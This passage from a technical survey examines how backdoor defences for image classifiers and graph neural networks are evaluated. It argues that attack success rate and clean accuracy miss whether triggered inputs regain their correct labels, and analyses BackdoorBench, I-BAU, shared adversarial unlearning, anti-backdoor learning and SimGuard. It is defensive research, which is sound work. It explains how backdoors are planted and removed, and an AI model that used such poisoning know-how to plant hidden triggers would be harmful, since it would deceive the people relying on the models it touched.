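$$\text{RIR}_A = \frac{0.88 - 0.01 + 1}{2} = 0.935 \qquad \text{RIR}_B = \frac{0.08 - 0.01 + 1}{2} = 0.535$$

B's RIR is barely above the 0.5 of a defence that does nothing. Whenever cleaning lowers ASR and raises R-Acc, the two scores differ by exactly half the growth in the gap:

$$\text{DER} - \text{RIR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}})$$

The gap here was 0 before cleaning, 7% after A and 87% after B, which accounts for the differences of 0.035 and 0.435.

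DER and RIR, calculated from the figures in the table above, also rank real defences in opposite orders. Against each attack, Fine-Pruning has the higher DER and the other defence has the higher RIR. Against the label-consistent attack, Fine-Pruning scores 0.997 on DER and 0.566 on RIR, while Neural Cleanse scores 0.965 and 0.810. Against the input-aware attack, Fine-Pruning scores 0.991 and 0.714, while plain fine-tuning scores 0.983 and 0.944. Against WaNet, Fine-Pruning scores 0.943 and 0.800, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning scores 0.919 and 0.856.

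A useless model can even have a higher DER than an untouched one. In the 2022 experiments, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense, which replaces ordinary training with a procedure meant to keep backdoors out, sometimes failed completely on VGG-19. Against an attack whose trigger is a wave pattern, the resulting model had a clean accuracy of 10.00%, an ASR of 0.00% and an R-Acc of 11.11%. A model would get these scores by giving every picture the same label, as long as that label wasn't the target. The VGG-19 model's DER is 0.64, higher than the 0.5 for leaving the backdoor in place, and its RIR is 0.20. Against BadNets, the same defence and network produced an ASR of 100%, presumably because the model gave every picture the target label.

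The clean-accuracy term matters for RIR as well, since R-Acc leaves out pictures whose correct label is the target. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training pictures that seem poisoned and trains the model to get their given labels wrong. Against BadNets on PreAct-ResNet18, its ASR was 0.00% and its R-Acc was 89.02%, but its clean accuracy was only 83.32%. The model probably did better with the trigger than without it because it now outputs the target label too rarely. A tenth of the clean test pictures belong to the target class. If the model is as accurate on clean pictures of the other nine classes as on triggered ones, its accuracy on the target class is about 32%.

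Wu and colleagues define both scores but mostly use the one for target avoidance. Their list of evaluation metrics includes C-Acc, ASR, R-Acc and DER but not RIR. Their overall comparison of attacks and defences is a heat map of DER, and most of their later analysis uses ASR alone.

### How high R-Acc can go

One problem with RIR is that its highest possible value depends on the dataset. Starting from an R-Acc of zero, a perfectly cleaned PreAct-ResNet18 would have an RIR of about 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet, where its clean accuracy is only 58%, and 0.97 on CIFAR-10. A reader comparing these scores could easily conclude that the defence worked less well on Tiny ImageNet.

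Clean accuracy is itself too high a standard when the trigger makes a picture harder to recognise, as the yellow square did for Gu's honestly trained network. The fair ceiling is the accuracy $R_0$ of a never-poisoned model with the same architecture and training, measured on the same triggered inputs. An evaluator can then work out how much of the possible recovery a defence achieved:

$$\frac{\text{R-Acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{R-Acc}_{\text{before}}}{R_0 - \text{R-Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

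In the example above, if a never-poisoned model gets 92% of the triggered pictures right, A achieves 99% of the possible recovery and B achieves 9%. But if the trigger covers so much of the picture that a never-poisoned model gets only 12% right, B achieves 89%. A would then be far more accurate than the never-poisoned model, which is possible because a defence that trains on triggered pictures with their correct labels can teach a model to handle the trigger better than one that was never attacked.

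BackdoorBench reports normally trained models' accuracy on clean pictures only, so it doesn't supply $R_0$. The models on which attacks failed provide a rough substitute. The label-consistent attack barely worked on EfficientNet-B3, where ASR was 1.61% with no defence. That model's clean accuracy was 62.09% but its R-Acc was 47.72%, so the trigger lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points with almost no backdoor in place. WaNet also largely failed on this network, with an ASR of 7.93%, and R-Acc was only about two points below clean accuracy.

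This changes how the label-consistent results look. Against that attack at 10% poisoning, the highest R-Acc for any of the nine defences on any of the five networks was 62.00%. Neural Cleanse reached that figure, so it may have recovered nearly everything there was to recover. Fine-Pruning's 13.32% is still very poor. The trigger may also explain nine of the 11 pairs with a low ASR and an R-Acc below 70%. Those nine involve the label-consistent attack, the wave pattern or the Blended trigger, and no defence got above 70% on any of these three attacks. The trigger cannot explain the other two pairs, Fine-Pruning against the input-aware attack and against WaNet, because other defences reached 91% and 87% on those attacks.

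Researchers cannot take the R-Acc ceiling from another paper. Hou and colleagues tested a blended trigger on a never-poisoned CIFAR-10 model, and their result would put the ceiling near 30%. In BackdoorBench, however, Neural Cleanse reached an R-Acc of 74.13% against Blended on VGG-19. The two triggers may differ in strength, or Neural Cleanse may have made the model more robust than it would have been without an attack. Finding out which would require testing a never-poisoned VGG-19 on BackdoorBench's own triggered pictures.

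### What defence papers report

Most defence papers report much less than BackdoorBench does. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences had a reported attack success rate (ASR), while about 48% and 39%, respectively, had a reported clean accuracy.

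The review names ten commonly used metrics, and R-Acc is not among them. Three measure the model's performance: clean accuracy, ASR and certified accuracy, which is accuracy with a mathematical guarantee. Six measure how well a method detects backdoors or poisoned data, and the last is running time. The appendix groups rarer metrics under "other", so any papers that report R-Acc would fall there. Its guidelines for future evaluations recommend ASR, clean accuracy, running time and a test on models without a backdoor, but not R-Acc.

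Some of these omissions are reasonable, because the 183 papers include methods that only detect poisoned data or suspect models, and R-Acc doesn't apply to a defence that never produces a repaired model. The review doesn't give separate figures for defences that produce one.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, and their results show what can go wrong when defences are scored only on ASR and clean accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, neural attention distillation left models with a clean accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing. The models' average ASR was 50.0%, even when nobody had poisoned the training data. Each model was probably giving every picture the same label, which in half the runs happened to be the target.

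That failure at least shows up in clean accuracy. Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, with an average ASR of at most 1.4% and a clean accuracy of about 71%. These results are good, but they would be the same if the model gave triggered pictures any of the 998 wrong labels other than the attacker's target.

The field's usual description of the task may be part of the reason. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, compared 16 methods for cleaning models in 122,236 experiments. They describe the aim as removing the backdoor behaviour while preserving the model's original ability to classify, which does not specify what the model should output when the trigger is present. Fine-Pruning's results on MobileNetV3-Large could therefore count as a success, since the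 model no longer outputs the target and still classifies clean pictures well.

Even papers whose stated goal is the correct label, such as the one by Karim and colleagues, don't always report whether the cleaned model gives it. The 2025 review can't show how common this mismatch is, because it recorded each paper's metrics and threat model but not which output the defence was meant to restore.

Cost is no excuse in image classification. To compute ASR, a researcher already has to collect the cleaned model's label for every triggered picture, and R-Acc only requires comparing the same labels with the original ones. (Free text is harder to score, because a question can have many acceptable replies.)

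## Shared adversarial unlearning and graph defences: training a model away from the target

Many cleaning methods change a model's weights to minimise a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the designer wants. If the loss is low for every answer except the attacker's, the training does not favour the correct one. This may be one reason BackdoorBench found defences with a low ASR and poor recovery.

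*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from adversarial examples and derives its loss from an explicit bound on the attack success rate.

### Adversarial examples that fool both models

Let $h$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ a small alteration from some allowed set. The altered image is an adversarial example for $h$ if $h(x+\epsilon)\neq y$. Wei's team assumes that adding the trigger is one of the allowed alterations. Every triggered image on which the attack succeeds is then an adversarial example, because the model mislabels it.

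The adversarial risk $\mathcal{R}_{adv}$ is the share of images outside the target class that some allowed alteration can make the model misclassify. ASR can never exceed this risk, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can reduce ASR by training the model to withstand every allowed alteration, though this usually lowers clean accuracy a lot.

To reduce that cost, Wei and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the backdoored model and compare its answers with those of the model being cleaned. They sort the adversarial examples for the cleaned model into three types:

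| Type | Backdoored model's label | Cleaned model's label |
|---|---|---|
| I, "shared" | Wrong | The same wrong label |
| II | Correct | Wrong |
| III | Wrong | A different wrong label |

A backdoored model might read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. If the cleaned model also reads it as a speed limit, the image is a shared adversarial example (type I). If the cleaned model reads it as a warning sign, the image is type III. Among triggered images where the backdoor used to work, the share of type I is the ASR, the share of type III is the gap between avoiding the target and answering correctly, and the share the cleaned model classifies correctly is R-Acc.

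### What the tighter bound leaves out

A triggered image that worked on the backdoored model can only work on the cleaned one if both give it the target label, which makes it a shared adversarial example. For images on which the trigger worked, Wei and colleagues therefore drop types II and III from the risk and call them irrelevant to mitigation. (For images on which it never worked, they keep every type, so that cleaning doesn't make those images vulnerable.) The result is a smaller quantity, $\mathcal{R}_{sub}$, that still bounds the attack:

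$$\text{ASR} \le \mathcal{R}_{sub} \le \mathcal{R}_{adv}$$

The proof is sound, and for target avoidance the tighter bound is a pure gain. Label recovery loses a guarantee, though. Under the same assumption, every triggered image that the cleaned model gets wrong is an adversarial example, so

$$1 - \text{R-Acc} \le \mathcal{R}_{adv}$$

No such inequality holds for $\mathcal{R}_{sub}$. Suppose the trigger worked on every image, and the cleaned model gives every altered image a wrong label that differs from the backdoored model's. Then $\mathcal{R}_{sub}$ and ASR are both zero, but R-Acc is also zero.

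### The two-level training loop

The defender has the usual small clean dataset, 5% of the training data in most of the experiments, and can't tell which images the trigger works on. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all clean images as if it worked on them. Training then goes as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored model. The copy will become the cleaned model, and the original stays frozen.
2. For each clean image in a batch, search for an alteration that makes both models give the same wrong label. The search takes five steps and may change no pixel by more than 0.2.
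3. Update the copy's weights to reduce a loss on the clean and altered images, then return to step 2 with the next batch.

The search in step 2 maximises a weighted sum of two terms. One is high when both models give the correct label a low probability. The other is high when the two models' output probabilities are similar. Neither term is part of the loss for the weights in step 3, which is

$$L_{cl} + L_{sar} = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[\tilde y\neq y]\,\log\bigl(1-p_{\tilde y}(x+\epsilon)\bigr)$$

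Here $p_k$ is the probability that the copy gives to label $k$, and $\tilde y$ is the label that the frozen backdoored model gives to the altered image.

The first term, $L_{cl}$, is low only when the copy gives the correct label, but it covers only unaltered images. The second term, $L_{sar}$, covers the altered images and can be low for any answer that differs from the backdoored model's. It uses the correct label $y$ only to check that the backdoored model was wrong. If the copy gives "speed limit" a probability of 2% for the altered stop sign, $L_{sar}$ is $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$, whether the other 98% is on "stop" or "warning".

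The gradient of $L_{sar}$ tells us which answer replaces the old one. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores could move freely, a training step of size $\eta$ on this term would change them by

$$\Delta z_{\tilde y} = -\eta\, p_{\tilde y}, \qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\, p_{\tilde y}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_{\tilde y}} \quad (k\neq\tilde y)$$

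Every other label gains in proportion to the probability it already has, so the runner-up gains most. If the model's second choice for the altered stop sign is "warning", this term pushes it towards "warning". The correct label wins only if it was already the runner-up, or if training on clean images moves it ahead. (Real scores depend on shared weights, so they don't move this freely.)

Wei and colleagues also tested a stricter update on Tiny ImageNet, which kept the search for shared examples but trained the model to label the altered images correctly. Against BadNets, ASR was almost the same, at 0.30% with the stricter update and 0.27% with their own method, but clean accuracy was 37.21% instead of 50.60%. Against the two other attacks in the test, clean accuracy was 13 and 15 points lower with the stricter update. They didn't report R-Acc for this comparison, but there was little room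 to improve it against BadNets. Their own method reached an R-Acc of 51.15% in the main experiments, about the same as its clean accuracy of 51.52%.

### A loss that requires the correct label

Two years earlier, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, had built the correct label into the loss. Their stated goal is that the model's answer should be the same with and without the trigger, $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$. Their method, I-BAU, looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

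$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\bigr)$$

The inner maximisation finds the single alteration $\delta$ that most increases the loss on the correct labels when added to all $n$ clean images, as a fixed trigger would be. It uses the correct labels because the defender doesn't know the target. The outer minimisation trains the model to output the correct label despite $\delta$, so any wrong answer is penalised. For example, if the model gives a stop sign a 98% probability of "warning" and 1% of "stop", its loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$.

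The two problems depend on each other, because changing the weights also changes which $\delta$ is worst. When Zeng's team alternated between them, using an existing method to find $\delta$, ASR varied widely over 20 runs. I-BAU instead estimates how $\delta$ would shift with the weights and includes that estimate in each update (the "implicit hypergradient" of the title).

Zeng and colleagues also bound the probability that the cleaned model gives an altered image any wrong label, so their theory is about recovering the correct one. For linear classifiers, the bound is the error on the clean images, measured with a safety margin, plus terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of clean images. The bound is loose when $n$ is small. With the 100 clean images of their hardest test, one of these terms is about 0.37 at 95% confidence.

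The I-BAU experiments measure how often the attack succeeds (ASR), but not how often the model classifies triggered images correctly (R-Acc). Against eight attacks on GTSRB, I-BAU cut ASR to between 0.04% and 5.11% and kept clean accuracy at 97.75% or more. The paper's only evidence of recovery is a plot in which triggered images move back into the cluster of their correct class.

Wei and colleagues supply the missing figures, since they ran I-BAU alongside their own method. These are averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB:

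| Setting | Defence | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 5% poisoned | None | 92.84% | 93.44% | 6.16% |
| | I-BAU | 88.44% | 13.50% | 66.23% |
| | Shared adversarial unlearning | 91.13% | 2.51% | 78.30% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, 10% poisoned | None | 86.54% | 94.88% | 4.68% |
| | I-BAU | 85.71% | 44.48% | 43.75% |
| | Shared adversarial unlearning | 84.96% | 3.92% | 49.73% |
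| GTSRB, VGG19, 10% poisoned | None | 95.84% | 87.31% | 6.01% |
| | I-BAU | 95.80% | 3.42% | 58.21% |
| | Neural Cleanse | 95.92% | 3.93% | 78.50% |
| | Shared adversarial unlearning | 96.04% | 2.53% | 39.85% |

The GTSRB results are consistent with the loss determining how well a model recovers the correct label. All three defences have an ASR below 4% and nearly the same clean accuracy, but the two that train on correct labels recover far more. Neural Cleanse does so by training the model to ignore its reconstructed trigger, which Zeng and colleagues treat as a special case of their own loss. Against the input-aware attack, shared adversarial unlearning had an ASR of 0.01% but an R-Acc of only 11.34%. Neural Cleanse had an ASR of 0.02% and an R-Acc of 94.22% against the same attack, so the trigger hiding the sign does not explain the low R-Acc of shared adversarial unlearning.

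On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, by contrast, shared adversarial unlearning recovers more correct labels than I-BAU, even on the four attacks where both got ASR below 6%. On one of these, which hides a different faint trigger in each image, its R-Acc was 85.87% against I-BAU's 78.57%. So a loss that accepts wrong answers doesn't always produce them, though the network matters a good deal. Wei and colleagues take their high average R-Acc on PreAct-ResNet18 as evidence that the method recovers the correct labels, which is fair for that network. Recovery is much weaker on VGG19. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the method's DER, the benchmark score based on ASR, was 96.60%, close to Neural Cleanse's 96.72%, but its R-Acc was only 32.77%, compared with 88.01% for Neural Cleanse.

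Both methods also lack the real trigger, so they train on substitutes for it. If the real trigger lies outside the allowed alterations, neither loss covers it. On Tiny ImageNet, WaNet's largest pixel change averaged 0.348, well over the limit of 0.2, and shared adversarial unlearning failed to remove the WaNet backdoor.

### Raising the loss on suspected images

Anti-backdoor learning works during training, so the defender has the poisoned data itself. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, noticed that networks learn poisoned images much faster than ordinary ones. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, their method keeps the loss on each image from settling below 0.5. Poisoned images slip under that level anyway, and the method sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It then trains on

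$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{suspects}}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr]$$

where $y$ is the label that came with the data. For a poisoned image that is usually the target label $t$, and the minus sign means that training makes it less likely. The loss contains no term for the original label, which the defender doesn't know. With free scores, a training step on a suspect gives

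$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1-p_t), \qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\, p_k \quad (k\neq t)$$

This step has the same direction as the one in shared adversarial unlearning and differs only in size. As $p_t$ approaches zero, the step in shared adversarial unlearning shrinks to zero, while this one stays near its maximum. That may be why the anti-backdoor model in BackdoorBench seemed to output the target label too rarely on clean pictures.

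The method works with few suspected images. If an attacker poisons 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the defender isolates 500, so at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the rest of the data with the target label. The average attack success rate across ten attacks still fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, with a clean accuracy of 84.76%.

Li and colleagues want a model as good as one trained on clean data, which implies that it should give triggered images their original labels. But they report only attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, so in some of their comparisons it is hard to judge which method does this better. Against BadNets, with a fifth of the data isolated as suspect, retraining from scratch on the rest gave an ASR of 11.21% and anti-backdoor learning gave 3.04%, with clean accuracy of about 86% in both cases.

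BackdoorBench measured an R-Acc of 89% for anti-backdoor learning against BadNets. Most of the training set still has correct labels, and training on it probably restores the correct answers, which the loss on the suspected examples doesn't do.

### Graph networks and the Defense Recovery Rate

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires label recovery for graph neural networks. These models label each node in a network, such as each paper in a citation network by subject, using the node's features and those of its neighbours. An attacker plants a backdoor by giving some nodes in the training graph the target label and attaching a few extra nodes, the trigger, to them.

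Earlier graph defences aimed only to stop the model from giving triggered nodes the target label. Liu and colleagues object that this turns a targeted backdoor into an untargeted one, and require each node to return to the label it had before the attack. They contrast this with RIGBD, which identifies suspicious nodes by randomly dropping connections and then trains the model to make the target label less likely for them.

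Their measure is the Defense Recovery Rate (DRR). As they describe it, it compares a node's prediction before the attack, $f_c(v)$, with the defended model's prediction when the trigger is attached, $f_p(v)$. Over the set $V_t$ of triggered nodes, that is

$$\text{DRR} = \frac{1}{|V_t|}\sum_{v\in V_t}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_p(v)=f_c(v)\bigr]$$

The formula printed in the paper instead counts a node as recovered when neither prediction is the target label. This would measure target avoidance, since a node whose predicted label moved from "physics" to "biology" would pass. The reported numbers fit the description better than the formula. On the Cora citation network, Liu's defence, SimGuard, has a DRR of 100% and an ASR of 5.78%. Under the printed formula, the nodes still receiving the target label would count as failures, so DRR could not reach 100%.

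Unlike R-Acc, DRR uses the model's earlier prediction as its reference, whether right or wrong, and includes nodes that the model already put in the target class. A defence can therefore have a high DRR even when its ASR is also high. On Flickr, a network of images, SimGuard ended with an ASR of 86.08% and a DRR of 99.78% against an attack called DPGBA. The model already gave most of those nodes the target label before the attack, and SimGuard restored its earlier predictions, including the wrong ones.

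SimGuard gets a DRR of at least 95% in every test in the main comparison, because it removes the trigger instead of retraining the model's response to it. Trigger nodes made by existing attacks resemble each other much more than ordinary nodes do. SimGuard uses that similarity to find them, trains a detector on them and deletes them, which restores a node's own features and neighbours. Image triggers blend into the pixels, so a defender can't simply delete them.

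### Expected recovery when training only pushes nodes off the target

Liu and colleagues' Proposition 6.1 estimates how well a defence like RIGBD can do. Let $K$ be the number of classes and $\rho$ the share of triggered nodes that the model predicted as the target before the attack. The proposition assumes that the trigger dominates the node's features, the original labels are evenly distributed, and training pushes probability evenly towards the non-target classes.

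A node that had the target label before the attack cannot get it back, because training has pushed every triggered node off that label. These nodes make up a share $\rho$ and contribute nothing. The remaining share, $1-\rho$, originally had one of the other $K-1$ labels. If each of those labels is now equally likely, a node gets its old one back with probability $1/(K-1)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{DRR}] = \rho\cdot 0 + (1-\rho)\cdot\frac{1}{K-1} = \frac{1-\rho}{K-1}$$

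If the target class has its proportional share, $\rho = 1/K$, this simplifies to $1/K$:

| Classes $K$ | $\rho$ | Expected DRR | Expected recovery, leaving out nodes that already had the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With two classes, the whole loss comes from nodes that already had the target label. With 200 classes, nearly every node ends up wrong.

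The assumption of an even push is doubtful. The gradient in Liu and colleagues' proof is the one given above for anti-backdoor learning, in which each non-target label gains in proportion to its current probability, so the push is even only if those labels start out equally likely. Liu and colleagues also note in the proof that a node recovers only if its true label was the model's second choice before the retraining.

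The formula can hold without an even spread, however. Suppose the retrained model gives label $k$ to a share $q_k$ of triggered nodes, regardless of their original labels, and that a share $\pi_k$ had label $k$ before the attack. Expected recovery is then

$$\sum_{k\neq t} q_k\,\pi_k$$

If the original labels are evenly distributed, every $\pi_k$ equals $(1-\rho)/(K-1)$, and the sum is the same whatever the $q_k$ are. A model that sends every triggered node to one non-target class therefore recovers as many nodes, on average, as one that assigns them to non-target classes at random. The average changes only if the new label still depends on the original one.

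### Measured recovery against the prediction

Liu and colleagues tested the proposition's setting with a version of RIGBD that was given every attacked node during training, so that imperfect detection couldn't explain the result. This version brought the attack success rate below 2% in every test.

A fair prediction needs a value for $\rho$, which can be roughly estimated from other defences that failed. When nearly every triggered node still gets the target label, the nodes that match their earlier prediction are mostly those that already had that label, so the DRR of a failed defence is close to $\rho$. The table gives the DRR predicted from the defence with the highest ASR in each test, followed by the measured DRR of the idealised RIGBD. GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are the three attacks that train a generator to make their triggers.

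| Dataset | Classes | GTA: predicted, measured | UGBA: predicted, measured | DPGBA: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 14%, 16% | 14%, 16% | 14%, 25% |
| PubMed | 3 | 39%, 41% | 39%, 79% | 29%, 33% |
| Physics | 5 | 20%, 16% | 21%, 51% | 12%, 10% |
| Flickr | 7 | 17%, 78% | 17%, 77% | 1%, 9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 3%, 36% | 3%, 2% | 2%, 49% |

(The table omits CiteSeer, for which the paper lists three classes although the standard version has six.)

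In seven of the fifteen tests, the measured rate is within five percentage points of the prediction, and in the other eight it is 8 to 62 points higher. The seven matches support the claim that training a model away from the target can leave it classifying nodes no better than chance. They don't show that the nodes are spread evenly across classes, since sending every node to one wrong class would give similar numbers. This may be happening on Cora, where recovery is exactly 15.86% under two different attacks.

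The high rates on Flickr probably don't reflect much repair either. In the DPGBA test, the model had put more than 90% of the triggered nodes in a single class before the attack. If it favours that class generally, a retrained model that assigns triggered nodes to it will match most of their old labels under the other two attacks, which target a different class. The 36% and 49% on OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, are harder to explain this way, and the trigger may not have wiped out the original features.

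Against a fourth attack, SBA, which attaches random nodes, recovery rates are 53% to 87% on the same datasets. SBA is weak, with an ASR of at most 52% before any defence, so its trigger clearly doesn't dominate the features, which is an assumption of the proposition.

For image models, the matching prediction for R-Acc is $1/(K-1)$, because R-Acc leaves out images of the target class. That is 11.1% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on GTSRB and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues' results with VGG19 include some of the worst recoveries for shared adversarial unlearning:

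| Dataset | Attack | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc | Predicted R-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wave pattern (SIG) | 84.87% | 0.11% | 10.82% | 11.1% |
| GTSRB | Input-aware | 96.48% | 0.01% | 11.34% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blended, 5% poisoned | 39.47% | 0.01% | 5.14% | 0.5% |

Only the CIFAR-10 result is as low as predicted. The other two are about five and ten times higher, though still poor. With PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, average R-Acc was above 78%, roughly seven times the prediction. So in most image models, making the target label less likely doesn't leave the remaining labels equally likely, because the network still responds to the rest of the image.

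All-to-all attacks fit this explanation because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, a model with such a backdoor has to recognise the original class to output the next one. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, Wei and colleagues' method recovered the correct class much more often from all-to-all attacks than from single-target ones. R-Acc was 85.14% against 57.96% for the wave pattern, and 82.08% against 64.89% for Blended. The attacker also poisons the data differently in the two versions, which may explain some of the gap. But the results suggest that recovery is easier when the backdoored network retains information about the original class. Methods that correct a network's internal activations also rely on that information.

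## Correcting internal activations to restore the original class

If a backdoored network still represents the original class and the trigger only overrides it at a late stage, a defender could cancel the trigger's effect inside the network and recover the original answer. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) built a defence on this idea in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*. (This is a different Li from the one behind anti-backdoor learning.) Their goal is label recovery, meaning that triggered inputs should get their original class, "as though there is no trigger embedded". They measure success by source inference accuracy (SIA), another name for R-Acc.

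### How a trigger shifts activations

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Li's team ran the same CIFAR-10 pictures, with and without the BadNets patch, through ResNet-18 networks and compared the activations in the second-to-last layer. The two sets had almost the same distribution in a network without a backdoor, but in a backdoored network the patch moved the activations a long way, and in a similar direction for every picture.

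They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the patch, it was 0.002 without a backdoor and 0.32 with one. Across six kinds of trigger, it was at most 0.009 in clean networks and at least 0.27 in backdoored ones.

The similar direction matters for recovery. If a trigger changes each neuron's activation by roughly the same amount for every picture, a defender can subtract that amount, and the result still depends on the picture. If the trigger instead replaced the activations with a fixed pattern, nothing of the original picture would remain.

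### A theorem for two classes

Li and colleagues make this precise in a simplified setting. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and clean inputs of class $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The target label is +1, so triggered inputs start out in class −1. The trigger shifts their mean by $\epsilon$, to $-\mu+\epsilon$, and may change their variance to $\sigma_b^2$.

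The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each neuron's output using a mean $m_j$ and a variance $v_j$ stored during training. The activation of neuron $j$ is

$$a_j(x) = \gamma_j\,\frac{w_j^\top x - m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}} + \beta_j$$

where $w_j$, $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are trained weights. To give triggered inputs the same activation distribution as clean inputs from class −1, the defender leaves those weights alone and replaces the two stored numbers with

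$$m_j^* = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma}m_j + \Bigl(\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma}-1\Bigr)w_j^\top\mu + w_j^\top\epsilon, \qquad v_j^* = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma^2}\,v_j$$

The paper prints the second formula without the squares, but the first formula is correct only if the second includes them. When the trigger doesn't change the variance, the correction is $m_j^* = m_j + w_j^\top\epsilon$, which subtracts the trigger's contribution to that neuron.

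The theorem concerns partial corrections, in which a share $\alpha$ of the shift remains. The stored mean is $\alpha m_j + (1-\alpha)m_j^*$, and the stored standard deviation is mixed in the same proportions. At $\alpha=1$ the network is unchanged, and at $\alpha=0$ the correction is complete. Li's team prove that SIA falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises if the network gets each class right more than half the time, the attack works more than half the time, and $\sigma_b\le\sigma$.

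The algebra in their proof simplifies to a formula that they don't state. Let $A$ be the network's accuracy on clean inputs from class −1, $S$ the share of triggered inputs that the uncorrected network gets right, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then

$$\text{SIA}(\alpha) = \Phi\bigl((1-\alpha)\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(S)\bigr)$$

With $A=90\%$ and $S=5\%$, removing half the shift raises SIA from 5% to 43%, removing three quarters raises it to 71%, and removing all of it raises it to 90%. The formula also shows that the condition on the variances is unnecessary, since SIA falls with $\alpha$ whenever $A$ is larger than $S$.

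With two classes, though, label recovery and target avoidance are the same thing, so the theorem cannot separate them. Part of the argument extends to more classes: if triggered pictures of dogs had the same joint distribution of activations across all neurons as clean pictures of dogs, the network would label both equally well. But the practical method matches each neuron separately and pools the pictures from all the affected classes. If a trigger gave dogs the activations of cats and cats the activations of dogs, the pooled distributions could match perfectly while every answer was wrong. Evidence of recovery with ten or more classes therefore has to come from experiments.

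### From the theorem to a defence

A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they have to estimate it. The best-known way of doing so dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, searched for the smallest patch that sends clean pictures to a given label $t$. The patch consists of a pattern $P$ and a mask $M$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The search solves

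$$\min_{M,P}\ \ell\bigl(t,\ f((1-M)\,x + M P)\bigr) + \lambda\,|M|$$

over the defender's clean pictures, where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the mask counts. The defender repeats the search for every label. A backdoor gives pictures a short cut to its target label, so a label with a much smaller patch than the others is probably the attacker's.

Li's method builds on such a search and proceeds as follows:

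1. For every ordered pair of classes, look for the smallest alteration that turns clean pictures of one class into the other. Flag the pairs where it is abnormally small. If there are none, use the network as it is.
2. For each flagged target label, estimate one trigger from clean pictures of all the classes it affects.
3. Add that trigger to the clean pictures, and adjust a copy of the network until the histogram of each neuron's activations matches the histogram for the same pictures without the trigger.
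4. When a new picture arrives, run the original network. Keep its answer unless it is a flagged label, in which case use the corrected copy's answer.

(A disagreement between the two networks in step 4 can also serve as a warning that the picture contains a trigger.)

The adjustment in step 3 shifts and rescales each activation $z$ and then limits its range:

$$h_j(z) = \max\Bigl\{\min\Bigl\{\frac{z-c_j}{s_j},\ u_j\Bigr\},\ l_j\Bigr\}$$

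In networks with batch normalisation, Li's team adjust only the stored means and standard deviations. In ResNet-18, this changes fewer than 10,000 numbers and leaves the roughly 11 million trained weights as they were.

The objective in step 3 uses the network's own response to the clean picture as its reference and contains no labels. Shared adversarial unlearning, by contrast, pushes the network away from the target label, and I-BAU trains it towards the correct one.

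Clean pictures of a flagged class also go through the corrected copy, which subtracts a shift that their activations don't contain. This affects few pictures when the attack has a single target, but it can affect pictures of every class in an all-to-all attack, where every class is a target. With a faint chessboard trigger, clean accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points in the single-target attack and 4.8 points in the all-to-all attack.

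### Results with all three numbers

Li and colleagues compared their method with six others on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 clean pictures for each. The table shows results averaged over six triggers in single-target attacks. Attention relation graph distillation is a variant of neural attention distillation. Mode connectivity repair searches for a better network on a path between the backdoored network and a fine-tuned copy.

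| Defence | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.3% | 4.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 87.9% | 1.5% | 83.4% |
| I-BAU | 86.7% | 10.4% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 83.6% | 18.1% | 63.7% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.3% | 4.9% | 81.3% |
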